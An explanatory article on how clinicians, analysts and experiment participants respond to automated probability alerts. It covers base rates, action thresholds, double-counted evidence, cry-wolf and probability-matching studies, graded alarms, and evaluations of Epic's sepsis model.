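# How people respond to automated alerts that give a probability without an explanation

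## What a probability alert tells the person who receives it

A probability alert is an automated warning that gives the probability that an event is happening or will happen, or a score representing that probability. Hospitals use such alerts to identify patients who may be getting worse, child-protection agencies to sort reports of abuse and neglect, banks to find suspect payments, and schools and online services to look for threats. The software checks far more cases than any staff could, and a person decides what to do about the ones it flags. That person is often a nurse, caseworker or analyst, but can also be a supervisor with one team to send or a manager deciding whether anyone should answer the alerts at all. Most of these people learn how likely the event is but little or nothing about why.

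In an imaginary example with round figures, a doctor on night duty on a surgical ward gets an alert on her phone. It shows only a bed number, the words "possible internal bleeding" and "probability 14%". The patient had an abdominal operation the day before. She can wake the radiographer and send the patient for an urgent scan, or she can let the patient sleep and check on him later in her round.

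The doctor's screen leaves out three things: the system's track record, meaning how often its alerts turn out to be right; the reasons this patient's score is 14% when the score of the man in the next bed is near zero; and the data, meaning which readings went into the calculation and when they were taken. People who ask for "an explanation" may want any of these. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts all three as explanations. Its *What goes into an explanation?* has separate headings for the rationale of a decision, the data behind it, and the system's safety and performance, which includes accuracy and reliability. Most of the research requires a narrower definition, in which an explanation is information about why this case received this score, not about how accurate the system is in general. By that definition, a track record may be useful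 but is not an explanation. A list of inputs with their times is at best a limited explanation, though it is sometimes all the doctor needs.

### What the number is worth

Suppose that 2% of the ward's patients bleed internally after surgery. That is the base rate: how common the event is among all the cases monitored. The system catches 80% of the real bleeds, and it also flags 10% of the patients who are not bleeding. For every thousand patients the result is this:

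| | Bleeding | Not bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alerts, 16 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 14%, so six alerts in seven are false. This can happen even with good software. The system finds four bleeds in five, and an alert raises the probability of a bleed sevenfold, from 2% to 14%. Most alerts are false because the base rate is low. So few patients bleed that the tenth of non-bleeding patients who are wrongly flagged outnumber the four fifths of bleeding patients who are correctly flagged. On a ward where 20% of patients bleed, two in three of the same system's alerts would be correct.

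A general claim about accuracy can hide all of this. The ward's system gets 898 patients in a thousand right, so its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but software that never sent an alert would be 98% accurate. Labels on a screen can be just as unclear. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) discusses an imaginary flight-booking tool that displays "the model's confidence in its prediction". A traveller cannot work out the chance of a delay from that figure, because the label does not specify what the confidence is conditional on.

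The doctor's figure is at least a probability of the thing she cares about. She can take it at face value if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be real, and likewise for other scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the ward's system is well calibrated and produces only two scores, 14% with an alert and a little under 0.5% without one. The score on the screen then equals the positive predictive value. Real systems produce a range of scores, and their positive predictive value is an average over everything they flag, including both alerts at 60% and alerts at 5%. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a system useful. A system that gave every patient on the ward 2% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which patients were at higher risk.

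Somebody also had to choose the alert threshold, the score at which the system sends an alert. In safety work, the threshold tends to be low. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach", which aims above all to miss as few critical events as possible and which accounts for the large number of false alarms in almost all such workplaces. A lower threshold on the ward might catch some of the four missed bleeds, but it would also produce more needless messages at night. Such messages contribute to alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts caused by their number and their frequent errors. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that operators are likely to ignore a system that produces too many false alarms.

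Research on alarms distinguishes two responses: compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is holding back because the system is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends these terms because they describe observable behavior and imply nothing about what the person feels. A doctor may comply with every alert because hospital rules require it, while thinking the software worthless. Compliance and reliance can also differ from each other. Among the 886 patients without an alert, only four are bleeding, so silence on this ward is good evidence of safety even though an alert is poor evidence of a bleed. An override is a decision that goes against what the score suggests, such as leaving a patient asleep when the score is high enough to warrant a scan, or scanning a patient whose score is near zero.

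### When 14% is enough

A doctor who knows that six alerts in seven are false may feel entitled to sleep through them. Whether she is depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a real case, compared with not acting on it, and let C be the cost of acting on a false one. If the probability of a bleed is *p*, acting gains B with probability *p* and loses C with probability 1 − *p*. Acting is worthwhile when

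*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to *p* > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the expected benefit of acting outweighs the expected harm, as the person deciding values them. If a timely scan for a bleeding patient gains 9 units and a needless scan loses 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so the doctor should act at 14%. Over the full 114 alerts, she gains 16 × 9 = 144 units and loses 98, which leaves her 46 units ahead of a colleague who ignores them all. About six in seven of her scans will find no bleed, but she is right to order each one because the probability is above her threshold.

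*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It uses the broad name "decision threshold" because the choice may be about a referral or a conversation rather than treatment. Most alerts call for a choice of that kind. Pauker and Kassirer wrote the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who is not ill.

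The probability at which someone chooses to act implies how much worse they consider a missed case than an unnecessary treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* shows that someone who acts at 5% must consider a missed case 19 times worse. Clinicians' thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious patch in the lung, where they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy.

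Two people can therefore be right to respond differently to the same alert. The night supervisor, for example, might have a single scanner and a queue. Each scan then delays another patient, which raises its harm from 1 unit to 3, whether or not the person being scanned is bleeding. C rises to 3, B falls from 9 to 7, and the action threshold rises to 30%, so the 14% alert does not justify a scan for her. Whoever set the alert threshold may not have considered either woman's situation. When the alert threshold is below the action threshold, the recipient should decline some alerts, and a displayed probability lets her see which.

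The formula needs care when an alert concerns something that has not happened yet. A bleed is either there or not when the scan is done, but a future blood clot is an event that treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the clot can then be counted twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the value of treating it. They suggest taking the patient's predisposition as certain and comparing the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents half of all clots and causes harm as bad as a clot in 2 patients in 100, the threshold is 4%. C / (B + C) also gives the right answer if B counts only the damage that acting averts. On the ward, treating a real case in time is worth 10 units before the cost of the scan. If the scan and everything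 after it averted only half the damage, that value would fall to 5, B would fall to 4, and the action threshold would rise to 20%.

This doesn't answer whether the doctor is justified in believing that the patient is bleeding on the basis of statistics alone. Philosophers treat that question separately from what she should do.

### Evidence counted twice

Before deciding, the doctor opens the patient's chart and finds a normal blood-pressure reading from twenty minutes ago. Suppose such a reading turns up in 80% of false alerts and 20% of real ones, so it is four times as likely if the alert is false. How likely should she now think it is that the alert is real?

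If the model ran before the nurse entered the reading, the reading is new evidence. It lowers the odds of a real bleed by a factor of four, from 16:98 to 4:98, or a probability of about 4%. That is below her action threshold of 10%, so she is right to override the alert.

If the model did use the blood pressure reading, the probability is still 14%. The score already accounts for the flagged patient's normal blood pressure, and something else in his record must have kept it high. A doctor who lowers the probability because of the reading counts the same evidence twice, arrives at 4%, and does not scan a patient she ought to scan. Without an explanation, she cannot tell whether the model used the reading, because the screen and the chart are the same either way.

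A full account of the model's reasoning would show whether it used the blood pressure reading, but so might one extra line on the screen giving the time of the latest reading used. Without either, she can average the two estimates, 14% if the model had the reading and 4% if it didn't, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is. The result is at least 10% whenever she thinks it at least 60% likely that the model had the reading. That is probably a fair assumption for a number in the electronic chart, but a poor one for the colour of the patient's face or what his wife said at visiting time, so those are better grounds for an override.

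The overlap can also be partial, for example if the model used an earlier blood pressure and the new one partly repeats it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) allows for this in a formal model of advice, where the decision-maker may also have none, some or all of the algorithm's data. On the ward, only part of the factor of four needs to be new information, since a factor of about 1.5 is enough to bring 14% down to 10%.

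Double counting can just as easily cause too much alarm. Suppose an alert gives a 14% probability of a bleed, and the patient has a low reading that is four times as likely with a bleed as without one. A doctor who treats the alert and the reading as independent evidence will put the probability near 40%. If the model had already used the reading, the probability is still 14%, and she may be about to call a surgeon because she counted the same evidence twice.

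According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), how far a recipient should defer to a calibrated probability depends on what else she knows. If she has no relevant information beyond the model's, the probability is all she needs, and she does best to act on it directly. When she has other information, following the number can leave her worse off than using what she knows. In the extreme case, her private information settles the question and the model's data are useless. Ideally, the display would show a probability that is correct given both her information and the model's, which is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. Even the claim that the figure "stays at 14%" assumes that the model gave the blood pressure its proper weight, and a system can be calibrated on average while being wrong about particular groups of patients.

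*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect, the mistake of treating a system's output as independent of one's own information when both draw on shared evidence. In the model, the benefit of an alert is the value of the new information it adds, minus the loss from combining it badly with what the person already knew. This benefit depends on information overlap, the fraction of the system's information that is redundant given the person's own. With little overlap, alerts help even someone who neglects correlation. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes her decisions worse, and only a considerably better one makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the software to decide alone than for the person to decide after seeing the alert. This is surprising because a perfectly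 rational person is never worse off for receiving information she can ignore. The result is mathematical, however, and assumes a person who neglects the overlap completely. The paper does not estimate how many doctors do.

### How to tell whether trust was appropriate

Over-trust is following a score when one's own judgement would have done better. Under-trust is dismissing a score when following it would have done better. Both are easy to define and surprisingly hard to measure, and the obvious yardsticks fail on the ward. Suppose that without an alert the doctor would have left every one of the 114 flagged patients asleep, and that the model did not use the blood-pressure reading. Here are four ways of handling the alerts:

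| What the doctor does | Alerts followed | Decisions that match the outcome | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert | 100% | 14% | 46 |
| Acts on none | 0% | 86% | 0 |
| Acts unless the reading is normal | 28% | 80% | 96 |
| Acts on 28% of alerts at random | 28% | 66% | 13 |

We can learn almost nothing about the quality of these doctors from how often they agree with the system, because the best and one of the worst follow the same share of alerts. Accuracy in hindsight is no better a measure, since the doctor who ignores every alert has the highest score and helps nobody. If the model had used the reading, the third doctor's careful sorting would be no more useful than the fourth doctor's coin-tossing.

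Researchers have been slow to absorb this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people followed AI advice appropriately. (In this literature, "reliance" means following advice of any kind, not just holding back when a system is silent.) Eight of the studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether following the advice was a good idea. The studies also define over-reliance differently. Ten used a scheme that counts it as over-reliance when someone who is already wrong receives wrong advice and stays wrong. Another ten used a scheme that excludes this case because the advice changed nothing, and the remaining two used one that classifies it as "detrimental reliance". None of these definitions suits a probability alert very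 well, because they all require advice that is either right or wrong, and a probability such as "14%" can't be classified that way.

A sounder approach compares people with the best that anyone could have done on the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, look only at cases where the person's own first judgement differs from the AI's, since agreement may otherwise be coincidence. They work out how often an ideally rational person would side with the AI in those cases, and call anything above that rate over-reliance and anything below it under-reliance. They also measure how far each person's result falls short of the best attainable one, which is 96 in the table. The doctor who acts on every alert falls 50 short because she follows the AI too often. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss, and it accounts for her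 whole shortfall, since 46 is the best result anyone could get at that rate. The random doctor follows the AI exactly as often as she should but loses 83 by picking the wrong patients, which is discrimination loss. The first doctor needs to override the AI more often, while the second needs to get better at recognising when to override it.

Measuring errors by their average loss also shows which ones are minor. If the threshold for acting is 10%, ignoring a 14% alert loses 0.4 of a unit on average, while ignoring a 60% alert loses 5 units.

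A decision should be judged by what the person could have known at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself show a bad decision. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a doctor treats a skin lesion as a probable melanoma and it proves to be psoriasis. She did not err if melanoma was the more likely diagnosis on the evidence she had. Even if it was less likely, the harm of missing it might have justified testing for it.

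Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers running an experiment may call a participant's choice mistaken only if they gave her enough information to find the best one. She must know the available actions, what she would gain or lose from each in every outcome, and either the probability or enough about base rates and the system's past performance to work it out. The researchers must then score her choices by the payoffs they announced. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's failings, only 10 met this standard in at least one experimental condition. In the others, a participant who seemed biased may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

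When a study does meet it, a poor decision can have four sources, all of which could also occur on the ward. The doctor may start from a wrong base rate. She may misread the display, taking 14% for a score of 14 out of 20. She may combine the alert badly with what she already knows, for instance by counting the same evidence twice. Or she may have the right probability and still choose wrongly, for instance by waiting for 50% when 10% is enough. Outside the laboratory, doctors aren't given the values of B and C, so anyone who calls a doctor's decision mistaken has to defend an estimate of both.

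A further obstacle at work is that the decision often determines what anyone can find out afterwards. If a patient receives treatment after an alert and never deteriorates, either the alert was false or the treatment worked. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this "selective labels" problem in bail hearings, where nobody can observe what a defendant held to cash bail would have done if released without it. The paper proposes randomising, case by case, whether the judge sees the system's recommendation, and ensuring that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. Researchers can then measure the difference in error rates between assisted and unassisted decisions, though not either rate alone. Such a trial can establish whether a system's advice improved decisions on average, but not which individual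 decisions were mistaken.

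## Alarm experiments: how people respond to false alarms and graded warnings

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how often an alarm is right and knows afterwards which alarms were real, whatever the participant did about them. The experimenter also sets the payment for each outcome, so B and C are known. This removes most of the obstacles to judging whether a response was good. However, the participants are usually students, and the emergencies are imaginary. Few of the alarms show a probability. Most are lights or sounds, and people learn how often the alarms are right from practice or from the experimenter.

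### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to alarms after they have experienced false ones. The usual reference is *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In the 1970s, Breznitz threatened participants, cancelled the threat, and studied how much fear a second, similar threat aroused. Fear is an imperfect measure of response, since a calm person may still act on a warning. Later researchers measured whether people responded to an alarm and how fast.

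Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the share of warnings that were correct (the positive predictive value) and timed people's responses. People mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the warnings were correct, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. False alarms seem to have a similar effect outside the laboratory. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), hazard warnings with a high ratio of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

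These findings don't show that people are making a mistake, because people should ignore an alarm whose positive predictive value is below their action threshold. People who learned that the value was that low would show a cry-wolf effect. A mistake is easier to see when people answer some alarms and ignore others without being able to tell them apart.

### Answering an alarm as often as it is right

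Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and each alarm's colour and sound marked its urgency. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all of them or nearly none. Bliss (1993) also tested 138 students for a dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and found the same 90/10 split. In that study, urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

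Matching does worse than a fixed rule. Suppose that 70% of alarms are correct, both kinds of error are equally serious, and nothing distinguishes one alarm from the next. A matcher answers 70% of the alarms, in effect choosing them at random. She answers a real alarm in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and ignores a false one in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so she is right in 58% of cases. If she answered every alarm, she would be right in 70%.

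If a share *p* of alarms is correct, matching (answering that same share of alarms) is right in *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of cases. When *p* is above one half, always answering is right more often, by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The difference is largest at *p* = 75%, where always answering is right in 75% of cases and matching in 62.5%. At 25%, ignoring every alarm has the same advantage over matching. Two of the three conditions that Bliss and his colleagues chose were therefore the ones where matching loses the most accuracy. At 50% it loses none, since any policy is right half the time.

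When the stakes are unequal, the best fixed rule depends on the action threshold, but matching still does worse than that rule. The doctor in the earlier example gained 46 units by acting on all 114 of her 14% alerts. If she had matched her response rate to the probability, she would have acted on about 16 of them at random and gained about 6 units.

Answering only some alerts is a mistake only when the person has no information for choosing among them. The doctor who used a new blood-pressure reading to pick out 28% of her alerts did better than anyone else. People may also match because they think they have spotted a pattern in the sequence. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* tested this with money at stake and found that people still matched when there was no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers rated the fixed rule as better once they had read a description of it.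 They also scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the answers that first come to mind are wrong. Many people therefore seem to match on a first impulse that they never examined, which suggests that a sentence of training might help.

How common this is with alarms is less certain than the 90% figure suggests. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. About six times a minute, a container of product arrived at a control station. A green light and a message indicated that its molecular weight was acceptable, or a red light and a message indicated that it was too high. Participants could send the container for reworking or let it pass, while also doing sums to keep the plant supplied with chemicals. The screen showed no probability,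 but before the main task participants practised on 100 containers, hearing a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the lights were right and wrong. Correct decisions earned two points and wrong ones lost two, so the action threshold was 50%.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked in five groups, whose red alarm lights were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In the 70% and 90% groups, 16 of 21 people answered nearly every alarm. In the other three groups, the average response rate nearly equaled the percentage of alarms that were correct, which looked like matching. But 16 people in those groups ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. When some people always answer and others never do, their average can look like matching even if nobody matches. The people who mixed their responses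 mostly answered more often than matching predicts. When half the alarms were correct, for example, they answered 66% of the time.

Participants who ignored the weak alarms were right to do so under this payment scheme, and the groups with weak alarms also completed more of the sums. The scheme treated a missed fault and a needless repair as equally bad, but few workplaces would do the same.

### When people can check

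The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues added a button that brought up an image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds away from the other task. Among the 80 students who had this button, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine red lights in ten were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. The group with the least accurate alarm made the right decision after 98% of alarms, compared with only 82% and 87% in the two groups with the most accurate alarms, who often trusted the light and skipped the check.

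People whose alarms were 90% correct accepted a one-in-ten risk of a needless repair, but people whose alarms were 10% correct would not accept the same risk of missing a fault, although either error lost them two points. The three groups with the less reliable alarms also completed fewer orders than the matching groups in the first experiment, about 61 on average against 75. A third experiment, with 60 students, nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, and people still checked most alarms unless 90% were correct. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did change how people used the checks.

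The image showed only whether there was a fault and gave no explanation, but that was enough for people who had been ignoring alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

Alarm systems miss events as well as raising false alarms. Joachim Meyer, who introduced the terms compliance and reliance, argued that the two kinds of error should affect different behaviour. Compliance when an alert comes should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance while the system is silent should depend on how often silence is right. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

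The part about misses has held up well. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave students in a flight simulation an alarm that missed between 6% and 31% of engine faults, and tracked their eye movements. Every group working with an alarm was better at catching faults, counting those the alarm caught, than a group without one. To achieve this, the group with the worst alarm gave more attention to the engine gauges, and its relative performance on another task declined. An earlier review of 22 studies, which Onnasch and colleagues summarise, found that an alarm becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. That figure refers to the automation's overall reliability, not the share of alerts that are correct.

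False alarms did more damage than Meyer's argument predicts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no help, while others heard a voice say "one" when the automation detected a fault. Over 80 trials, half with a fault, one version of the automation made no errors, another gave 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and a third missed 32 faults but gave no false alarms. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

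In the group with false alarms, silence always meant there was no fault. Yet before any alarm had sounded, these participants steered worse than those with perfect automation, apparently because they were watching the gauge. They were also worse at telling real faults from normal readings than people with no automation. The misses had no detectable effect on compliance.

The steering result may reflect preparation for an alarm rather than distrust of silence. Alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds from the start, and nearly half of them were false. Someone who expects an alarm in nine trials out of ten, and expects to have to verify it, may do well to look at the gauge early.

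Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided this problem by showing a signal on every trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a stand-in for scanning luggage. In some blocks a red light ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") came first, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The experimenters measured how far each light shifted people's answers from those they gave without a light. Changing how often green was right, from 75% to 95%, made no difference to how people treated red. But when green was right 90% of the time, people relied on it if red was right 95% of the time and gave it no weight if red was right only 75% of the time.

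The participants also trusted the lights too little. Even with the better lights, they did worse using the image and the light together than they could have done by copying the light alone. They had full feedback and were paid by results.

It is unclear why false alarms should make people rely less on silence when the silence is reliable. One proposal is that people notice false alarms more than misses, but the feedback in this experiment made both equally visible, which counts against the simplest version of that idea. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop relying on silence. The behaviour of the students who checked nearly every poor alarm fits this. But the effect did not appear in the first chemical-plant experiment, where everyone in the three groups with the weakest alarms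 let the green-lit containers pass, however many of the red lights were false. On balance, the distinction between compliance and reliance is useful, but a designer can't assume that extra false alarms will harm only the response to alarms.

### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm shows how probable an event is, usually in a few grades, instead of giving a yes or no. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. In their own test, which had only four participants, the likelihood alarm had an advantage over an ordinary alarm only when people were busy.

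Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey later tested graded alerts in the simulated chemical plant. With a single red light that was correct 43% of the time, participants answered about 70% of alarms. Another group had the same alerts sorted into red alarms, which were correct 88% of the time, and warnings, which were correct 29% of the time. This group answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. They ignored more alerts overall than the first group, but the ones they ignored were more often false. In versions of the task where participants could check the alerts, they checked 92% of the ungraded alarms and 37% of the red alarms in the graded system, and grading left them more time for their other work.

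A second experiment, reported by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added another grade and divided 44 students among three displays. Each display gave 68 alerts per hundred containers, about 29 of them correct. The four-stage display used green for normal, yellow for "potentially too high", amber for "probably too high" and red for "too high". Participants saw these words and colours, not percentages, but after practice the experimenters told them how often each grade was correct. Participants could not check the alerts, and they lost two points for each wrong decision.

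The table gives the average responses. The error figures are calculated from those responses, assuming that people could not tell alerts of the same colour apart. They exclude the one fault that every display showed as green.

| Display | Share of alerts correct | Alerts answered | Expected errors | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert grade | 43% | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Two alert grades | Red 88%, yellow 29% | Red 16 of 16, yellow 12 of 52 | 22 | 17 |
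| Three alert grades | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | Red 16 of 16, amber 12 of 18, yellow 1 of 34 | 18 | 17 |

With one grade of alert, the best policy was to ignore every alert, because each had a 43% chance of being correct and the points made responding worthwhile only above 50%. Separating out the red alarms gave people alerts worth acting on. Adding a third grade, amber, couldn't improve the best possible result, because amber alerts were correct only half the time. It still helped, because people responded to fewer alerts that they should have ignored. With two grades, they had responded to about a quarter of the lower-grade warnings, which had a 29% chance of being correct. With three, the lowest grade had an 18% chance, and they responded to almost none of those warnings. Measured errors also fell as grades were added, and were lowest in the four-stage group.

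The gain came from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, though with groups of about 15 people they could easily have failed to detect a moderate one. They also noticed that people treated yellow like green and most amber alerts like red, in effect turning four stages back into two, so a single alarm with a stricter threshold might do as well. The Berlin laboratory later tested a single red light that covered only the red and amber cases, and it did better than the graded displays. Of its alarms, 69% were correct, everyone responded to them, and people missed fewer faults than with either graded display.

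That result depends on the stakes. About 6 of the 34 yellow alerts (18%) were real, so ignoring all of them is sensible when the action threshold is 50%. For the doctor whose threshold is 10%, they are worth acting on, and treating all 34 as green would lose 26 units at her values. A stricter alarm would not show her these alerts. Graded warnings suit a workplace where people have different thresholds, provided the recipients know what each grade means and don't take the lowest one to mean "safe".

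### From students to professionals

Matching, or responding to alarms about as often as they are true, does worse than the best fixed rule for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, whether a student or a surgeon. The chemical-plant experiments can't show how many professionals match, because even groups of students differ so much.

Some evidence comes from people with relevant training. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where participants looked as they flew a simulated drone with no automated monitor, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew attention towards the gauges and away from other tasks, as they did among the students they tested. They add that this experiment and a similar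 one with pilots had too little statistical power to support a firm conclusion.

Security analysts, who sort computer alerts all day, would be a good group to test. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares three interfaces for them, one without confidence scores, one with raw scores and one with calibrated scores. No analysts took part. Instead, a computer applied a rule for each interface to recorded network traffic: escalate at 50%, at a raw score of 70%, or at a calibrated probability of about 9%. The 9% threshold assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that escalates at 9% will miss fewer attacks than one that waits for 70%, so the large improvement reported for it doesn't show how people read scores. The paper includes a plan for a study with human participants.

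Laboratory tasks also differ from work in ways that probably change behaviour. In the graded-alarm experiments, 30% of containers were faulty, because a realistic rate would have made the sessions far too long. Participants knew how often each light was right, which many professionals are never told, and no one blamed them for a miss. Since students avoided misses even when the scoring gave them no reason to, people who could lose a patient or a job may well try even harder to avoid them.

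A student could check by opening the image of a container, which showed the answer for certain in eight seconds. A nurse who checks an alert by going to the bedside gets more evidence, some of which the model may already have used, but still has to decide.

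## Sepsis alerts: clinicians deciding whether to believe a score

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cite an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017, and report that each hour's delay in giving antibiotics is associated with a 4% to 7% rise in an adult's risk of death. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, and no single test settles the diagnosis. Treating someone who doesn't have sepsis also does harm, because antibiotics have side effects and promote bacterial resistance, and the large volumes of fluid in standard treatment can be dangerous for someone with a failing heart or kidneys.

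A clinician who gets a sepsis alert can start by going to look at the patient. This is a smaller step than treatment, so it is justified at a lower probability of sepsis than antibiotics are. Going to the bedside and then withholding antibiotics can be a good response to an alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. (Epic's Deterioration Index, which covers decline from any cause, is a separate product.) The sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. The score looks like a percentage, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it isn't an absolute probability.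 A doctor who sees a score of 30 can't tell from it whether sepsis is likely enough to act on unless she knows what proportion of patients with that score at her hospital turn out to have sepsis.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the original model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate of sepsis, so it doesn't show how often an alert will be right.

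One likely reason for the poor result is that the original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this among the possible causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected that suspicion, and a doctor who took a high score as independent support would have counted her own opinion twice.

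Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested tuned versions at four American health systems, on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits, about 3% of which involved sepsis. At each site they set the threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
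|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth, so a doctor who moves between them can't rely on her old sense of what a score means. The table also shows the effect of the base rate. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, because only 1.8% of the MetroHealth visits in the analysis involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

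In the last two columns, the percentages count each patient once and treat a flag as correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay, whereas the final column is based on every score above the threshold and whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The longer period is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to put someone on a watch list, and over a whole stay clinicians would need to check only four to eight alerts per case. If the alert calls her to the bedside at once, the 12-hour figure is closer to her experience. Answering every alert at the Michigan rate makes sense only if she thinks finding one case is worth at least 34 needless checks. That may well be true if each check is a quick look at the patient, but it is much less likely if each alert leads to a course of intravenous antibiotics.

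The new model was still a clear improvement on the old one, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four sites. Only 7% to 14% of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also tested whether the new model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, by counting only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to identify severe illness). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site. Doctors could therefore have learned something new from some of these alerts.

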